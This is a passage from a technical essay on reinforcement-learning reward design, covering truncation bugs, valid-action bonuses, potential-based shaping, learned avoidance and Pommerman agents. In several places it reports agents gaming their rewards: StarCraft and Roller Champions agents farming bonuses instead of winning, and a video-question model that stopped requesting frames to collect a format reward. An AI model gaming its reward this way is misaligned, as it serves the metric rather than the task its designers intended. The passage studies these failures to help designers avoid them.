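Errors in a library can also stop the penalty from reaching earlier steps. *PPO bug*, a post on the forum of the Ray software project, gives an example in which state A leads to state B, and B leads to a reward and the end of the game. The critic rated B at 0.95, so with γ = 0.99 the target for A should have been about 0.94, but Ray's code returned 0. The fault appeared with PPO's λ set to 0, where the algorithm relies entirely on the critic's estimate for the next state. MatthewCWeston (2026), in *Fix two substantial edge cases in PPO's value target calculation*, traced it to a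 termination flag that came one step too early, and found that the same code also treated truncations as terminations. At λ = 0, a tie penalty would have trained only the agent's last step. One of the project's maintainers agreed with the diagnosis, but the fix was still under review in late January 2026 because it might have broken another algorithm.

### Remedies and their costs

If the time limit is a rule of the game, the first fix is to label the timeout a termination. This takes almost no computing time, though the programmer may have to replace the standard wrapper. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a short test that catches the error by checking that the target equals the immediate reward on every terminal step. A programmer can apply this test to the duel by playing a game to the time limit and confirming that the code marks the last step as terminal and that its target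 is exactly −0.5.

When a time limit exists only for convenience, reaching it should still count as truncation. If the critic's estimates are too poor to rely on, *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) suggests letting episodes run longer, until discounting makes the missing rewards negligible. The number of extra steps needed rises steeply with γ. By the paper's bound, if no reward exceeds 1, keeping the error below 0.01 takes about 920 extra steps at γ = 0.99 and about 11,500 at γ = 0.999.

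Showing the clock is also easy, since it adds only one number to the agent's inputs. The Farama Foundation's *Observation Wrappers* includes a ready-made tool for it. Pardo and colleagues compared PPO with and without the remaining time as an input on 19 simulated control tasks, and found that including it significantly improved performance and stability. However, the agent may learn tactics that make sense only at the deadline. Their one-legged robot learned to dive forward just before time ran out, which gained distance but would have ended in a fall. In the duel, an agent that sees the clock attacks at the last second instead of waiting endlessly, which the designer may not want either.

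An agent can also use the clock to memorise a fixed sequence of moves. The clock tool in SB3 Contrib's *Source code for sb3_contrib.common.wrappers.time_feature* has a test mode that guards against this by freezing the clock at its starting value. The result can mislead designers, because a duelling agent that had correctly learned to attack on the last step would never attack in that test.

A higher discount factor gives the tie penalty more weight early in the game. In the duel with p = 0.4 and D = 0.5, attacking immediately is better than never attacking when γ exceeds about 0.998. At γ = 0.999, attacking immediately is worth −0.2 and never attacking is worth −0.303. An agent that can see the clock would still wait, because attacking on the last step is worth −0.121. Only γ = 1 removes the advantage of delay, but it also makes hiding the clock more harmful to training. When Pardo and colleagues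 set γ to 1, PPO without the clock often diverged drastically, because states that looked the same led to very different returns. Designers who raise the discount factor should therefore usually show the agent the clock as well.

The designer could instead leave γ at 0.99 and enlarge the tie penalty, but D would have to exceed 30 for attacking at once to be better than never attacking. Unity recommends keeping the magnitude of rewards within about 1 for stable training. A penalty of 30 would also make a guaranteed loss far better than a tie for any agent still waiting near the end. A small penalty on every step, like those in the fighting games described earlier, avoids the long delay because it applies from the first step.

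## Small bonuses for valid actions, and how they add up

The agent can receive a per-action bonus from the first step, unlike a tie penalty. Designers often add one to teach an untrained agent which commands the game accepts. Suppose the agent in the duel can also issue invalid commands, such as walking into a wall, and the designer gives it a bonus b for every valid action. Waiting, moving and attacking are all valid.

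### The sum of a small bonus

An agent that acts validly on all T steps of a game collects a total B, where

- B = bT without discounting
- B = b(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ) with a discount factor γ below 1

With a bonus of b = 0.005 per valid action, a time limit of T = 500 steps and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the discounted bonuses add up to 0.497. Discounting reduces a tie penalty of 0.5 at the time limit to 0.003, so waiting for the tie is worth about 0.49. Without the bonus, it would be worth about −0.003.

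An attack is also a valid action and earns the bonus, but it ends the game and so forfeits every later bonus. Attacking on the first step is better than never attacking if

p > (L − γᵀD + B − b) / (W + L).

With W = L = 1, a per-action bonus of 1/200 of the reward for a win raises the break-even win probability from 0.498 to 0.744. An agent that wins 70% of its attacks now does better by waiting, which is worth 0.493, than by attacking at once, which is worth 0.405.

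| Discount factor | Total bonuses | Return from waiting | Break-even win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.744 |
| 0.999 | 1.97 | 1.66 | None: waiting beats a certain win |
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.00 | None: waiting beats a certain win |

Raising the discount factor helps with a late tie penalty, but it makes the bonus problem worse. At γ = 1, the bonuses add up to 2.5, while a win is worth 1. The designer would have to cut the bonus to about 0.0006 for an agent that wins 40% of its attacks to prefer attacking immediately.

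On the last step, attacking and waiting both earn the final bonus, so the bonus no longer affects the choice. An agent that can see the clock should therefore collect 499 bonuses and then attack, if it wins more than 25% of the time. An agent that can't see the clock can't time its attack this way. If it attacks at a random moment, it gives up half the bonuses on average. Without discounting, it should attack only if it would win more than about 87% of the time.

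### Bonuses, fines and the length of the game

A designer could fine invalid actions instead of paying for valid ones. The two schemes look like opposites, but they differ only by a constant:

| | Valid action | Invalid action |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | b | 0 |
| Fine | 0 | −b |
| Difference | b | b |

Giving a bonus of b for each valid action is equivalent to fining each invalid action b and adding b to the reward on every step. If every game lasts the same number of steps, that constant adds the same amount to every policy's return and can't change which policy is best. If the agent's choices affect how long the game lasts, a positive constant favours long games and a negative one favours short games. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the extreme case, in which the agent receives the same reward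 on every step and nothing else, so it can only learn to make the episode as long or as short as possible. A later section covers a milder version, in which robots earn a reward for each step they stay upright.

In the duel, replacing the bonus with a penalty of 0.005 for invalid actions brings the break-even probability back to 0.498, since waiting and attacking are both valid. Subtracting 0.005 on every step would instead push the agent toward attacking. Without discounting, waiting would give a return of −3, so the agent should attack even if it were certain to lose.

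The fine has a danger of its own. Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, trained an attacking agent in a simulated network of ten machines. The attacker could exploit weaknesses to steal credentials, or use stolen credentials to connect to another machine and take it over. To connect, it had to name a machine, a port and a set of credentials, and many combinations were invalid. The researchers' program replaced each invalid action with a random valid one. They tried three ways of rewarding the agent when this happened, on a network with no defender:

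| Reward after an invalid action | Score in testing |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0 |
| Whatever the random replacement earned | 283 |
| 0 | 359 |

The penalized agent never chose to connect. It kept to actions that were always valid, even though they earned it nothing. This was passive, since a bolder policy scored hundreds of points on the same network. Caution was not the best policy under this reward, because an attacker that chose only valid connections would have earned points without being penalized. But most of a beginner's connections fail, and the agent seems to have given them up before it could learn which ones worked.

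The gap between 0 and 283 is large enough to take seriously. The advantage of a zero reward over no fine is less certain. Kunz and colleagues later tested an attacker trained with the zero reward and the same algorithm, and it averaged 321, with a margin of error of 34.

A bonus of 1 for every valid action would probably not have helped the penalized agent. Games on the undefended network ran for 2,000 steps, so the bonus would have added the same 2,000 points to every policy and would not have changed the incentive to avoid risky connections.

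### Agents that collect points instead of winning

*Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (Iskander, Alonso and colleagues, 2020) describes agents that play a team sport on a skating track. A team must carry the ball through a series of checkpoints before it may shoot at the goal. The designers gave the agents a reward of 2 for each point scored, and 0.05 times the checkpoint's number for each checkpoint passed. To encourage skating on the walls, they added a bonus of up to 0.003 for the ball carrier, which grew with the carrier's height on the wall. The agents quickly unlearned scoring and skated on the walls instead. A bonus for passing the ball failed in the same way.

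It takes 667 bonuses of 0.003 to match the reward for scoring one point, which may be why the bonus looked harmless. But training episodes ended after a single goal, so scoring cut off the bonuses, just as attacking does in the duel. The value of the lost bonuses depends on the discount factor. An endless stream of 0.003 is worth 0.3 at γ = 0.99 and 3 at γ = 0.999. A goal also requires a long sequence of correct moves, while the wall is always within reach, so an agent could learn to collect the bonus instead of scoring, even where scoring had the higher return.

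These agents were farming, staying busy and avoiding scoring because something else brought reward sooner. The bonuses were also unnecessary, since wall skating and coordinated passing both appeared consistently when Iskander and colleagues rewarded only progress towards winning. For invalid moves, they used action masking, which removes impossible actions from the agent's choices and so requires neither a bonus nor a penalty.

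Vinyals and colleagues trained StarCraft II agents on the game's running score, and the agents farmed points while staying passive. The score adds up a player's current resources, researched upgrades, and the units and buildings that are alive or under construction. Mining raises the score and losing a unit lowers it, but turning minerals into soldiers or destroying an enemy's soldiers leaves it unchanged. An attack therefore can't directly earn points, and it can lose many. A player's starting workers keep mining unless they are given other orders, so most of the agents just let them mine.

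The agents were not very good at farming either. More workers would have mined more minerals and raised the score faster. In a separate exercise that rewarded only gathering resources, the best agent averaged 3,978, compared with 7,566 for a Grandmaster, and it was the only agent that learned to build extra workers. The score gave the agents no reason to fight, but they failed to expand because they had not learned to.

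In the case from Dharna and colleagues, the agents that let enemy shields recover were playing the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit. The designers rewarded damage to shields as well as health, but subtracted nothing when the shields grew back. Suppose an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shield. Killing it without letting the shield recover earns reward for 150 points of damage, while letting the shield recover fully ten times before the kill earns reward for another 500. Waiting for the shields is a way of farming reward, although an observer who saw only the pauses might mistake it for timidity.

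Dharna and colleagues report similar behaviour in a 2021 NetHack competition, where many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels of the dungeon and killed monsters instead of going deeper. A designer can often find such profitable loops before training by adding up the rewards for the steps in each one.

### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known shaping failures to rewards that lacked a particular mathematical form. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might estimate how close the agent is to winning. The agent then receives, for each move from a state s to a state s′, the extra reward

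F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving to a more promising state usually earns something, and moving back costs something. Over three steps, with the usual discounting, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each middle state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Only the first and last states remain, however long the path is and however many loops it contains.

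*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, illustrates the difference with a bicycle on its way to a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1. If the designer adds 3 for every move forward, the bicycle gains 2 by going forward and loses 1 by going back, so it gets the most reward by repeating this forever. With a potential that rises by 3 at each position, moving back also subtracts 3, and the round trip totals −2, as it did without the bonus. Randløv and Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998, when an agent learning to ride a bicycle circled its starting point because they had rewarded it for riding towards the goal without penalising it for riding away.

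Shaping can still change which policy is best if the potential isn't zero where an episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that after N steps the shaped return equals the original return plus γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy, so it can't affect which is best, but Φ(s_N) depends on where the agent's actions end the episode. In his example, one ending gives no reward and has a potential of 1000, and another gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. One step from either ending, in a starting state with a potential of zero, the shaped returns are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the ending with no reward has the higher shaped return whenever γ exceeds about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, including at a time limit, prevents this.

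The valid-action bonus breaks this rule. Müller and Kudenko point out that a constant reward c on every step is equivalent to a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). In the duel, c = 0.005 and γ = 0.99 give a potential of −0.5. If that potential must be zero at the end, the agent receives 0.005 on every ordinary step and 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5 on the step that ends the game, whether by an attack or by a tie. Every policy then receives 0.5 in total, and the break-even probability returns to 0.498. The ordinary bonus leaves out that final reward, so an agent that attacks is never compensated for the bonuses it gives up.

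A potential-based reward for the StarCraft battles would have subtracted points as the enemy's shields grew back. Rewarding an agent for changes in its StarCraft II score also subtracts points when the score falls. But the score, which serves as the potential, isn't reset to zero at the end, so without discounting the rewards add up to the final score minus the starting one. When they replace the reward for winning, the agent is trained to raise its score instead of to win.

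*ViStep-RL* (2026), a method for training agents on long visual tasks, uses a similar difference on purpose. It rewards changes in progress, so an agent that loses a subgoal and regains it gets no net reward for the cycle. If it rewarded the progress held at each step, the agent would get the same subgoal's reward again on every later step. The return still includes the final progress because the designers want the agent to make progress.

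Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but it also doesn't ensure that the agent finds that policy. Müller and Kudenko trained agents to cross a grid of 25 by 25 squares, using the ideal potential, which is the true value of each square. Agents whose initial estimates of future reward were all −1 or all 1 still hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps, while those that started from zero learned fast. The classic guarantee also assumes that the potential stays fixed during training, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Later work has extended the guarantee to some potentials that change.

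### Fading the extra reward out

Designers can also remove a shaping reward once it has done its job. Bansal and colleagues did this with their simulated wrestlers and footballers. They paid the agent on step t

r_t = α_t s_t + (1 − α_t)R_t,

where s_t is the extra reward, which they called the exploration reward, and R_t is the reward for the result, which is zero until the last step. The weight α_t fell steadily to zero, over 500 rounds of training in most games and 1,000 in a penalty shoot-out. From then on, only the result counted.

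The extra reward was essential at first, because a humanoid that can't stand will almost never win by accident. In sumo, the researchers gave a humanoid 5 for each timestep it was upright and subtracted 5 for each timestep it was down, with further deductions for distance from the centre of the ring and for effort. With their discount factor of 0.995, an endless stream of 5 per timestep is worth 5/0.005 = 1000 before deductions, which equals the reward for an immediate win.

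The sumo agents that kept the extra reward throughout training were clearly passive. They did little but stand in the ring, as this arithmetic would predict. The researchers made the same comparison in the shoot-out, averaging over 800 games at several points in training, and fading again worked better and needed less training. Goalkeepers that kept the extra reward learned to stay on their feet but not to defend. Kickers that kept it carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. Those kickers were not passive, since they still tried to score, but a goalkeeper trained with fading beat them easily.

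The experiment supports fading out rewards that an agent can collect without winning. It doesn't show that fading is better than potential-based shaping, which the researchers did not try. Fading also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a good policy, because the agent may have settled into poor habits by the time the extra reward is gone.

### Language models that play games

Bonuses for valid actions have become common again with language models, which write their moves as text and often produce something the game can't read. *MARSHAL* (2025) trains models to play tic-tac-toe and simple card games by self-play. It gives a reward of 0.05 for each correctly formatted action, while an invalid action brings a penalty of 10 and ends the game. *Strat-Reasoner* (2026) uses the same bonus and penalty, with rewards of 1 for a win at tic-tac-toe, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

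The bonus is ten times the one in the duel, but the games are very short. A tic-tac-toe player makes at most five moves, which earn 0.25 in total. Winning in three moves instead of five gives up only 0.10, so the bonus gives a model little incentive to prolong a game and none to prefer a draw. The same bonus would be risky in chess, where 20 extra moves would earn 1, as much as the difference between a draw and a win.

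The penalty of 10 is more worrying than the bonus. Tic-tac-toe has no safe way to pass, so a model can only avoid the penalty by learning the rules. In a game with a move that is always valid, the same penalty could teach a model to repeat that move, as the network attacker repeated its harmless actions. Other projects use smaller penalties. *MAGE* (2026) subtracts 0.5 for an invalid action, against 10 for a win and −10 for a loss. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) subtracts 5, and reports that this was enough to get valid actions early in training.

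*ChessArena* (2025) scores each move as a separate attempt, so a model can't accumulate legality rewards by prolonging the game. In preliminary tests, a reward split between legal moves (0.2) and the best moves (0.8) gave no steady improvement. The designers concluded that stable training needed a balance that also included a reward for correct formatting. One mixture they tried gave 0.1 for format, 0.3 for legality and 0.6 for a top move.

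An agent can learn to make more legal moves without playing well. In *The Weight of Silence* (2026), another chess project, the share of legal moves rose from 38% after imitation training to 61% after the full training programme, but the model found the best move only 9–10% of the time at every stage.

The closest parallel to passivity in language models comes from outside games. *FrameThinker* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about long videos and lets it request particular frames to inspect. Its designers first added a format reward about as large as the reward for a correct answer. The model soon stopped requesting frames, because answering at once, even with a guess, reliably earned the format reward, while a badly written request could lose all reward.

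The format reward can make guessing score higher than requesting frames, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a guess is always correctly formatted and is right 25% of the time. Requesting frames raises accuracy to 60% when the format is correct, but 40% of these attempts contain a format error and earn nothing. If a correct answer earns 1 and nothing else is rewarded, the average reward is 0.25 for guessing and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for requesting frames. Adding 1 for correct format raises the average to 1.25 for guessing, but only to 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96 for requesting frames. The designers dropped the format reward because an invalid request already ended the attempt, with no chance of a reward for the answer.

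A format reward did help in *Agent World Model* (2026), which trains models to use software tools and rewards correct format at each step. Without that reward, more than 20% of actions still had format errors after 50 rounds of training, and the models completed fewer than 40% of their tasks. With it, format errors quickly became rare, the models completed more tasks, and each attempt took about 27% less time. These models couldn't finish a task if they avoided format errors by doing nothing, whereas the video model could always guess.

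## Agents that stop attacking before they learn to attack well

An agent can become passive even when the reward favours attacking. Its early attacks mostly fail, and if it stops attacking because of those failures, it never gets the practice that would have made attacking worthwhile. This learned avoidance is probably why the network attacker stopped trying to connect to other machines after too many penalties.

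### How an agent gives up too early

Take the duel with W = L = 1 and, for now, no tie penalty and no discounting. Suppose attacks win 20% of the time at first and would win 70% after practice. A beginner's attack has an expected return of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, a practised agent's attack has 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and waiting has 0. The best policy is to attack in every game once the agent has the skill. Training can miss it in four steps:

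1. The agent tries both options and loses four attacks out of five.
2. Its estimate of the value of attacking falls. If the estimate starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards each result, ten attacks bring it to about −0.39 on average.
3. Waiting now looks better, so the agent attacks only as an occasional experiment, say in 1% of games.
4. Those few attacks give it little practice and still mostly lose, so the estimate settles near −0.6.

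The final estimate is accurate for the agent's current skill but far too low for the skill it could reach. If the chance of winning rises evenly from 20% to 70% over the first 1,000 attacks, it passes the break-even point of 50% after 600 attacks. An agent that attacks in every game would reach that point in 600 games and make up its early losses by about game 1,250. An agent that attacks in 1% of games would need about 60,000 games to reach the same point.

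A tie penalty helps if it is large enough and comes soon enough to affect the agent's choices. At D = 0.5, waiting (−0.5) is still better than a beginner's attack (−0.6). Without discounting, any penalty above 0.6 would keep the beginner attacking. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tie after 500 steps, the penalty would have to exceed 91.

Some algorithms directly adjust the probability of attacking instead of comparing estimates, and they can get stuck in the same way. If the agent attacks with probability a, and the network's output is turned into a probability in the usual way, the average update from each game is proportional to a(1 − a). The update is about 25 times smaller at a = 0.01 than at a = 0.5, so even if attacking has become worthwhile by then, the agent returns to it very slowly.

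### The hot-stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), researchers on human learning, called this pattern the hot-stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from a remark by Mark Twain, which Fujikawa (2009) retells in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*. A cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a hot stove again, or even on a cold one.

Denrell and March argue that learners who repeat whatever has worked become biased against risky and new options, which may look worse at first than they are. Learning more slowly or less precisely reduces this bias, but it also makes the learner stick longer with options that really are bad. Similarly, a designer who makes an agent keep experimenting with attacks also makes it spend longer on bad ones.

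Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers an option that pays 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner samples it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. Across many learners, the final estimate averages −0.141, and about 59% of learners end with an estimate below zero. Every learner calculates the average correctly, but a low early average is followed by only one sample that could correct it, compared with ten for a high one. If the standard deviation is five times as large, so is the bias.

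Bad luck alone produces that bias, and it fades as samples accumulate. An unskilled attacker must also improve through practice before more samples will raise its estimate of the value of attacking.

The strength of the effect varies across experiments with people. Fujikawa asked 42 students to choose 400 times between two unlabelled buttons. One always gave 3 points and the other gave 4 points with a probability of 80%, so the second gave slightly more on average. The students chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% in an earlier study of the same choice. Three students pressed it exactly once, which fits the hot-stove effect if that press gave nothing.

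### Why beginners blow themselves up in Pommerman

The most closely studied case in games is Pommerman. *Pommerman* (Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as a research version of the console game Bomberman. Four agents start in the corners of an 11-by-11 board, with wooden walls between them. On each step, an agent can move, stay put or place a bomb. The bomb explodes ten steps later and destroys any wood or agent within reach, including the agent that placed it. Bombs are the only weapon, and agents also need them to clear a path through the wood. The last agent or team alive wins, and the game is a tie after 800 steps.

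Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019), in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how dangerous this is for an untrained agent. They assumed that the agent has just placed a bomb and then moves at random while everything else on the board stands still. By counting every path it could take before the explosion, they found the share that ends in the flames:

| Situation | Chance that the agent kills itself |
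|---|---|
| Empty board, agent in the centre | 16% |
| Four corners of a typical starting board | 38%, 38%, 39% and 46% |
| Long corridor, powerful bomb | Only 1 path in about 2 million is safe |

An agent may need around eight bombs to reach its enemies. If each bomb carries a 40% risk of killing it, it survives all eight with a probability of 0.6⁸, or 1.7%. Even at the 16% risk on an empty board, it would survive only about a quarter of the time. Surviving alone earns no terminal reward, which comes only when the opponents are dead.

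### Removing the fatal moves

Gao and colleagues then trained agents with PPO against opponents that never moved. The agent had to blast through the wood and kill every opponent within 800 steps. Standard training ran for five days and 400,000 games (5,000 iterations of 80 games each) and never succeeded.

The rewards gave the agent some encouragement to attack. Killing an opponent earned 0.5, destroying a piece of wood earned 0.01, and stepping onto a square the agent hadn't visited recently earned 0.001, to discourage camping. But a loss scored −1 and a draw 0. A beginner's bomb that destroyed two pieces of wood earned 0.02 and carried a 40% risk of losing 1, so placing it lowered the agent's expected reward.

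In a second version, a small program checked each possible move before the agent chose. It calculated how many steps the agent would need after that move to get out of reach of every bomb, and removed the move if there wasn't enough time before an explosion. This resembles action masking, except that the removed moves are legal but fatal. If the agent can see the whole board and nothing else is moving, the program never removes the best move.

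With this check in place, the agents learned to win. Gao and colleagues then tested the trained networks against SimpleAgent, a hand-written program that comes with the game. They played 300 games in each mode:

| Mode | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent against three SimpleAgents | 125 (42%) | 41 | 134 |
| A team of two against two SimpleAgents | 210 (70%) | 17 | 73 |

A player as strong as SimpleAgent would win about 25% of the games in the first mode, or closer to 20% allowing for draws. The trained agents won considerably more often, although they had been trained only against opponents that stood still.

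Both versions used the same rewards, but only the one that protected the agent from its fatal mistakes learned to attack, which is good evidence that the reward was not the obstacle. When the reward is badly chosen, waiting earns more than attacking, so more practice only reinforces waiting. In learned avoidance, attacking would earn more reward, but the agent stops trying it before learning that. The two causes need different remedies, so designers need tests to distinguish them.

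The experiment doesn't show exactly how the first version failed. Gao and colleagues report how often it won but not how often it placed bombs, so it may have stopped placing bombs or kept blowing itself up.

### Agents that hid or placed no bombs

Resnick and colleagues describe agents that gave up bombing. They warn that an agent can learn to avoid killing itself by never placing a bomb, although it needs bombs to win. They give no figures for how often this happens. Later papers call it common, but often cite Resnick and colleagues for it, so they add little independent evidence.

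*Automated Gaming Pommerman*, a student report by Singh, Dhull and colleagues (2019), gives the most vivid description. Their DQN agent stopped placing bombs, looked for a corner between two walls and waited there for the others to eliminate themselves. It scored −1 in all five reported test games against three SimpleAgents. Five games are too few to judge its strength, since even an agent that wins a quarter of its games would win none of five about 24% of the time. The students also didn't count how many bombs the agent placed. Their description is plausible and matches the warning by Resnick and colleagues, but it is an anecdote about one agent.

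### Scoring a tie as a loss

Pommerman competitions do not score ties. The organisers replay a tied game, and if it ties again, they replay it with walls that close in until somebody wins. In training, however, the simulator gives −1 for a tie, the same as for a loss, according to *Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor, 2019). Gao and colleagues used 0 instead.

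Scoring a tie as a loss should remove any reason to hide, but only if the agent feels the penalty in full. Kartal and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, which leaves 45% of a penalty that is 800 steps away. Treating an attack as a single gamble, as in the duel, gives a break-even probability of

(1 − 0.45) / 2 ≈ 0.28.

A beginner agent that wins 20% of its attacks would still do better by hiding. Gao and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, so the penalty would have been practically zero at the start of the game, no matter how they scored ties.

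Opponents' mistakes can also reward hiding. RBC Borealis, the laboratory behind several of these studies, notes that an agent receives +1 when its opponent blows itself up, even if the agent did nothing to cause it. Training then reinforces whatever the agent was doing at the time, including standing in a corner.

Kartal and colleagues also tested a player that planned its moves by simulating possible continuations. Against an opponent that never moved, it won 88 of 200 games, killed itself in 4 and tied 108. It didn't learn from one game to the next, so learned avoidance can't explain the ties. It looked at most 25 moves ahead, so for most of the game its simulations stopped before the point where the game would end in a tie.

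But standard training did better than that planner against the same opponent, so it must have won more than 44% of its games. These games had only two players and a smaller, eight-by-eight board. An agent learning Pommerman therefore does not always become passive. The smaller board, the higher discount factor and the −1 for a tie may all have helped, but none of these teams trained the same agent under both ways of scoring ties.

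### What large terminal rewards do to learning

Multiplying every reward by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged but can make it harder to learn. None of these Pommerman studies varied the size of the rewards alone, so the argument for this effect is based mainly on arithmetic from the formulas they used.

Terminal rewards are noisy. An agent that wins 55% of its duels earns 0.1 per attack on average, but each result is +1 or −1. It takes about 400 attacks for the typical error in that average to fall to 0.05, half the average itself. A bonus of 0.005 for each valid action arrives on every step with no randomness, so an agent can learn to collect it within a few games. The bonus can therefore shape the agent's habits before the agent has attacked often enough to estimate reliably how much reward attacking brings.

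Raising the rewards for winning and losing to 100 makes each lucky or unlucky result change the network about 100 times as much in a simple update. Many current algorithms rescale their updates, which removes much of this effect. Resnick and colleagues found that neither DQN nor PPO learned to play well against SimpleAgent without a shaping reward and a very large batch, which averages each update over a lot of play. This is consistent with a problem of noisy updates, but they also blame the strong link between placing bombs and losing.

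Large rewards can also let the critic dominate training. Kartal and colleagues used A3C, an algorithm in which many copies of the agent play in parallel and train a shared network. Training minimises a combined score:

0.5 × (critic's squared error) + (policy term) − 0.01 × (entropy)

Entropy measures how random the policy is, and the last term encourages the agent to keep experimenting. If the designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the critic's squared error grows 100-fold, the policy term grows 10-fold and the entropy term stays the same. The critic and the policy share most of the network, so once the critic predicts returns on the new scale, training adjusts the shared layers mainly to reduce the critic's error.

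The weaker entropy term makes passivity more likely. Suppose attacking is worse than waiting by just 0.02. For a single choice between the two, the formula gives long-run odds of attacking of e^(−0.02/0.01), or e⁻², so the agent still attacks in about 12% of games and can discover that it is improving. With rewards ten times larger, the odds fall to e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. The entropy term can't keep the beginner in the earlier example attacking on either scale, because the gap there is 0.6.

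Clipping, or cutting off values beyond a limit, can make large rewards safer or much more harmful. PPO clips changes in the policy, so one huge reward can't overturn it in a single update. But the version that Gao and colleagues used also clips changes in the critic's estimate, and stops updating an estimate once it has moved 0.1 in an iteration. The critic can therefore get from 0 to the right value in about ten iterations when rewards are 1, but would need about 10,000 when they are 1,000, twice as many as in the entire failed run.

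Some designers clip rewards, for example to between −1 and 1. Unlike scaling, this can change the best policy. In the robot wrestlers' scheme of 2000 for a win, −2000 for a loss and −1000 for a draw, clipping would make a draw as bad as a loss and lower the break-even probability from 0.25 to 0. In the scheme of Bansal and colleagues, clipping would turn both the 5 for staying upright for a step and the 1000 for a win into 1. Dividing all the rewards by the largest one avoids these problems because it keeps their proportions.

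### Learning from examples and in stages

An agent can avoid the dangerous beginner's phase by copying a player that already survives its own bombs. In *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS*, Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019) let a planner choose the moves in one of 24 parallel training processes and trained the network to imitate those moves as well as to earn rewards. On the small board, these agents learned faster than agents trained the standard way, and against a rule-based opponent they also ended up with better policies. A weaker planner that ran 75 simulations per move helped more than one that ran 150, probably because it was faster and supplied more examples. Each result averages only three training runs.

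Singh and colleagues had a similar experience. After training an agent that hid in corners, they trained another to imitate SimpleAgent's play in about 600 games. The new agent was the last one standing in around 25% of games.

Other teams used a curriculum, a series of increasingly difficult training stages. In *Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman*, Peng, Pang and colleagues (2018) describe Navocado, their agent, which was the best learning agent in that year's competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. To keep it from learning not to place bombs, they changed its actions so that it either placed a bomb or chose one of the 121 squares to walk towards, rather than a direction. An untrained agent choosing at random would then pick the bomb once in 122 choices instead of once in six.

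Peng and colleagues also started with a discount factor of 0.5 and raised it gradually. They found that agents with a low discount factor tended to learn quick reactions, such as escaping from explosions. A low discount factor may also keep agents from learning to avoid placing bombs. At 0.5, a death ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its full value when the agent decides whether to place a bomb, while a death on the next step counts for half. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to run from a bomb that is about to explode, and almost none to stop placing bombs.

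Agents that didn't learn to place bombs near wooden walls early on never learned to do so, though they could still pick up advanced skills such as kicking bombs. Restoring the original discount factor didn't help. This suggests that an agent that misses a skill early may never learn it, but Peng and colleagues don't say how many agents this happened to.

Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, trained their agent against three kinds of opponent in turn. The first stood still, the second moved but placed no bombs, and the third moved and placed bombs. The agent advanced to the next kind once it won 55% of its games. It earned a reward of 0.005 for each bomb it placed and 0.1 for each item it picked up. At the end of the game, it received 1 for each dead enemy and −1 for dying or for a tie.

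Like Bansal and colleagues, they faded out the extra rewards, but they tied the fading to the agent's performance instead of the calendar. The weight on the extra rewards was

α = 1 − tanh(1.2x),

where x is the average number of enemies killed per game, from 0 to 2, and the final result had a weight of 1 − α. An agent that has killed nobody has α = 1, so it receives no penalty for blowing itself up and still earns a little for each bomb. At one kill per game, α is about 0.17, and at two it is about 0.02. If harder opponents bring the kill rate down, α rises again and the agent can afford to experiment. A version that faded the extra rewards on a fixed schedule got stuck against the second kind of opponent, although Huynh and colleagues say that a better schedule might have worked.

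After the curriculum, the agents trained by self-play for 200 million steps, with rewards based only on the final result. The finished agent had learned to trap enemies with bombs and kick bombs at them. It won 99% of its games against SimpleAgent, 88% against Navocado, and 96% against Skynet, an agent from the 2018 competition that removed fatal moves from its options. It did much worse against opponents that searched ahead during play or had teammates that could communicate, winning 30% of its games against one of them and less than 9% against each of the other five.

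## Robots that stand still

A walking robot faces much the same choice as the agent in the duel, with moving in place of attacking and falling in place of losing. Many designers give the robot a survival bonus, a reward for every time step it stays upright, and end the episode when it falls. A robot that falls therefore loses all the bonuses it would still have collected, even if the designer sets no separate penalty for falling. Designers often penalize effort and collisions too, and a motionless robot avoids most of those penalties.

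### What a humanoid earns by standing

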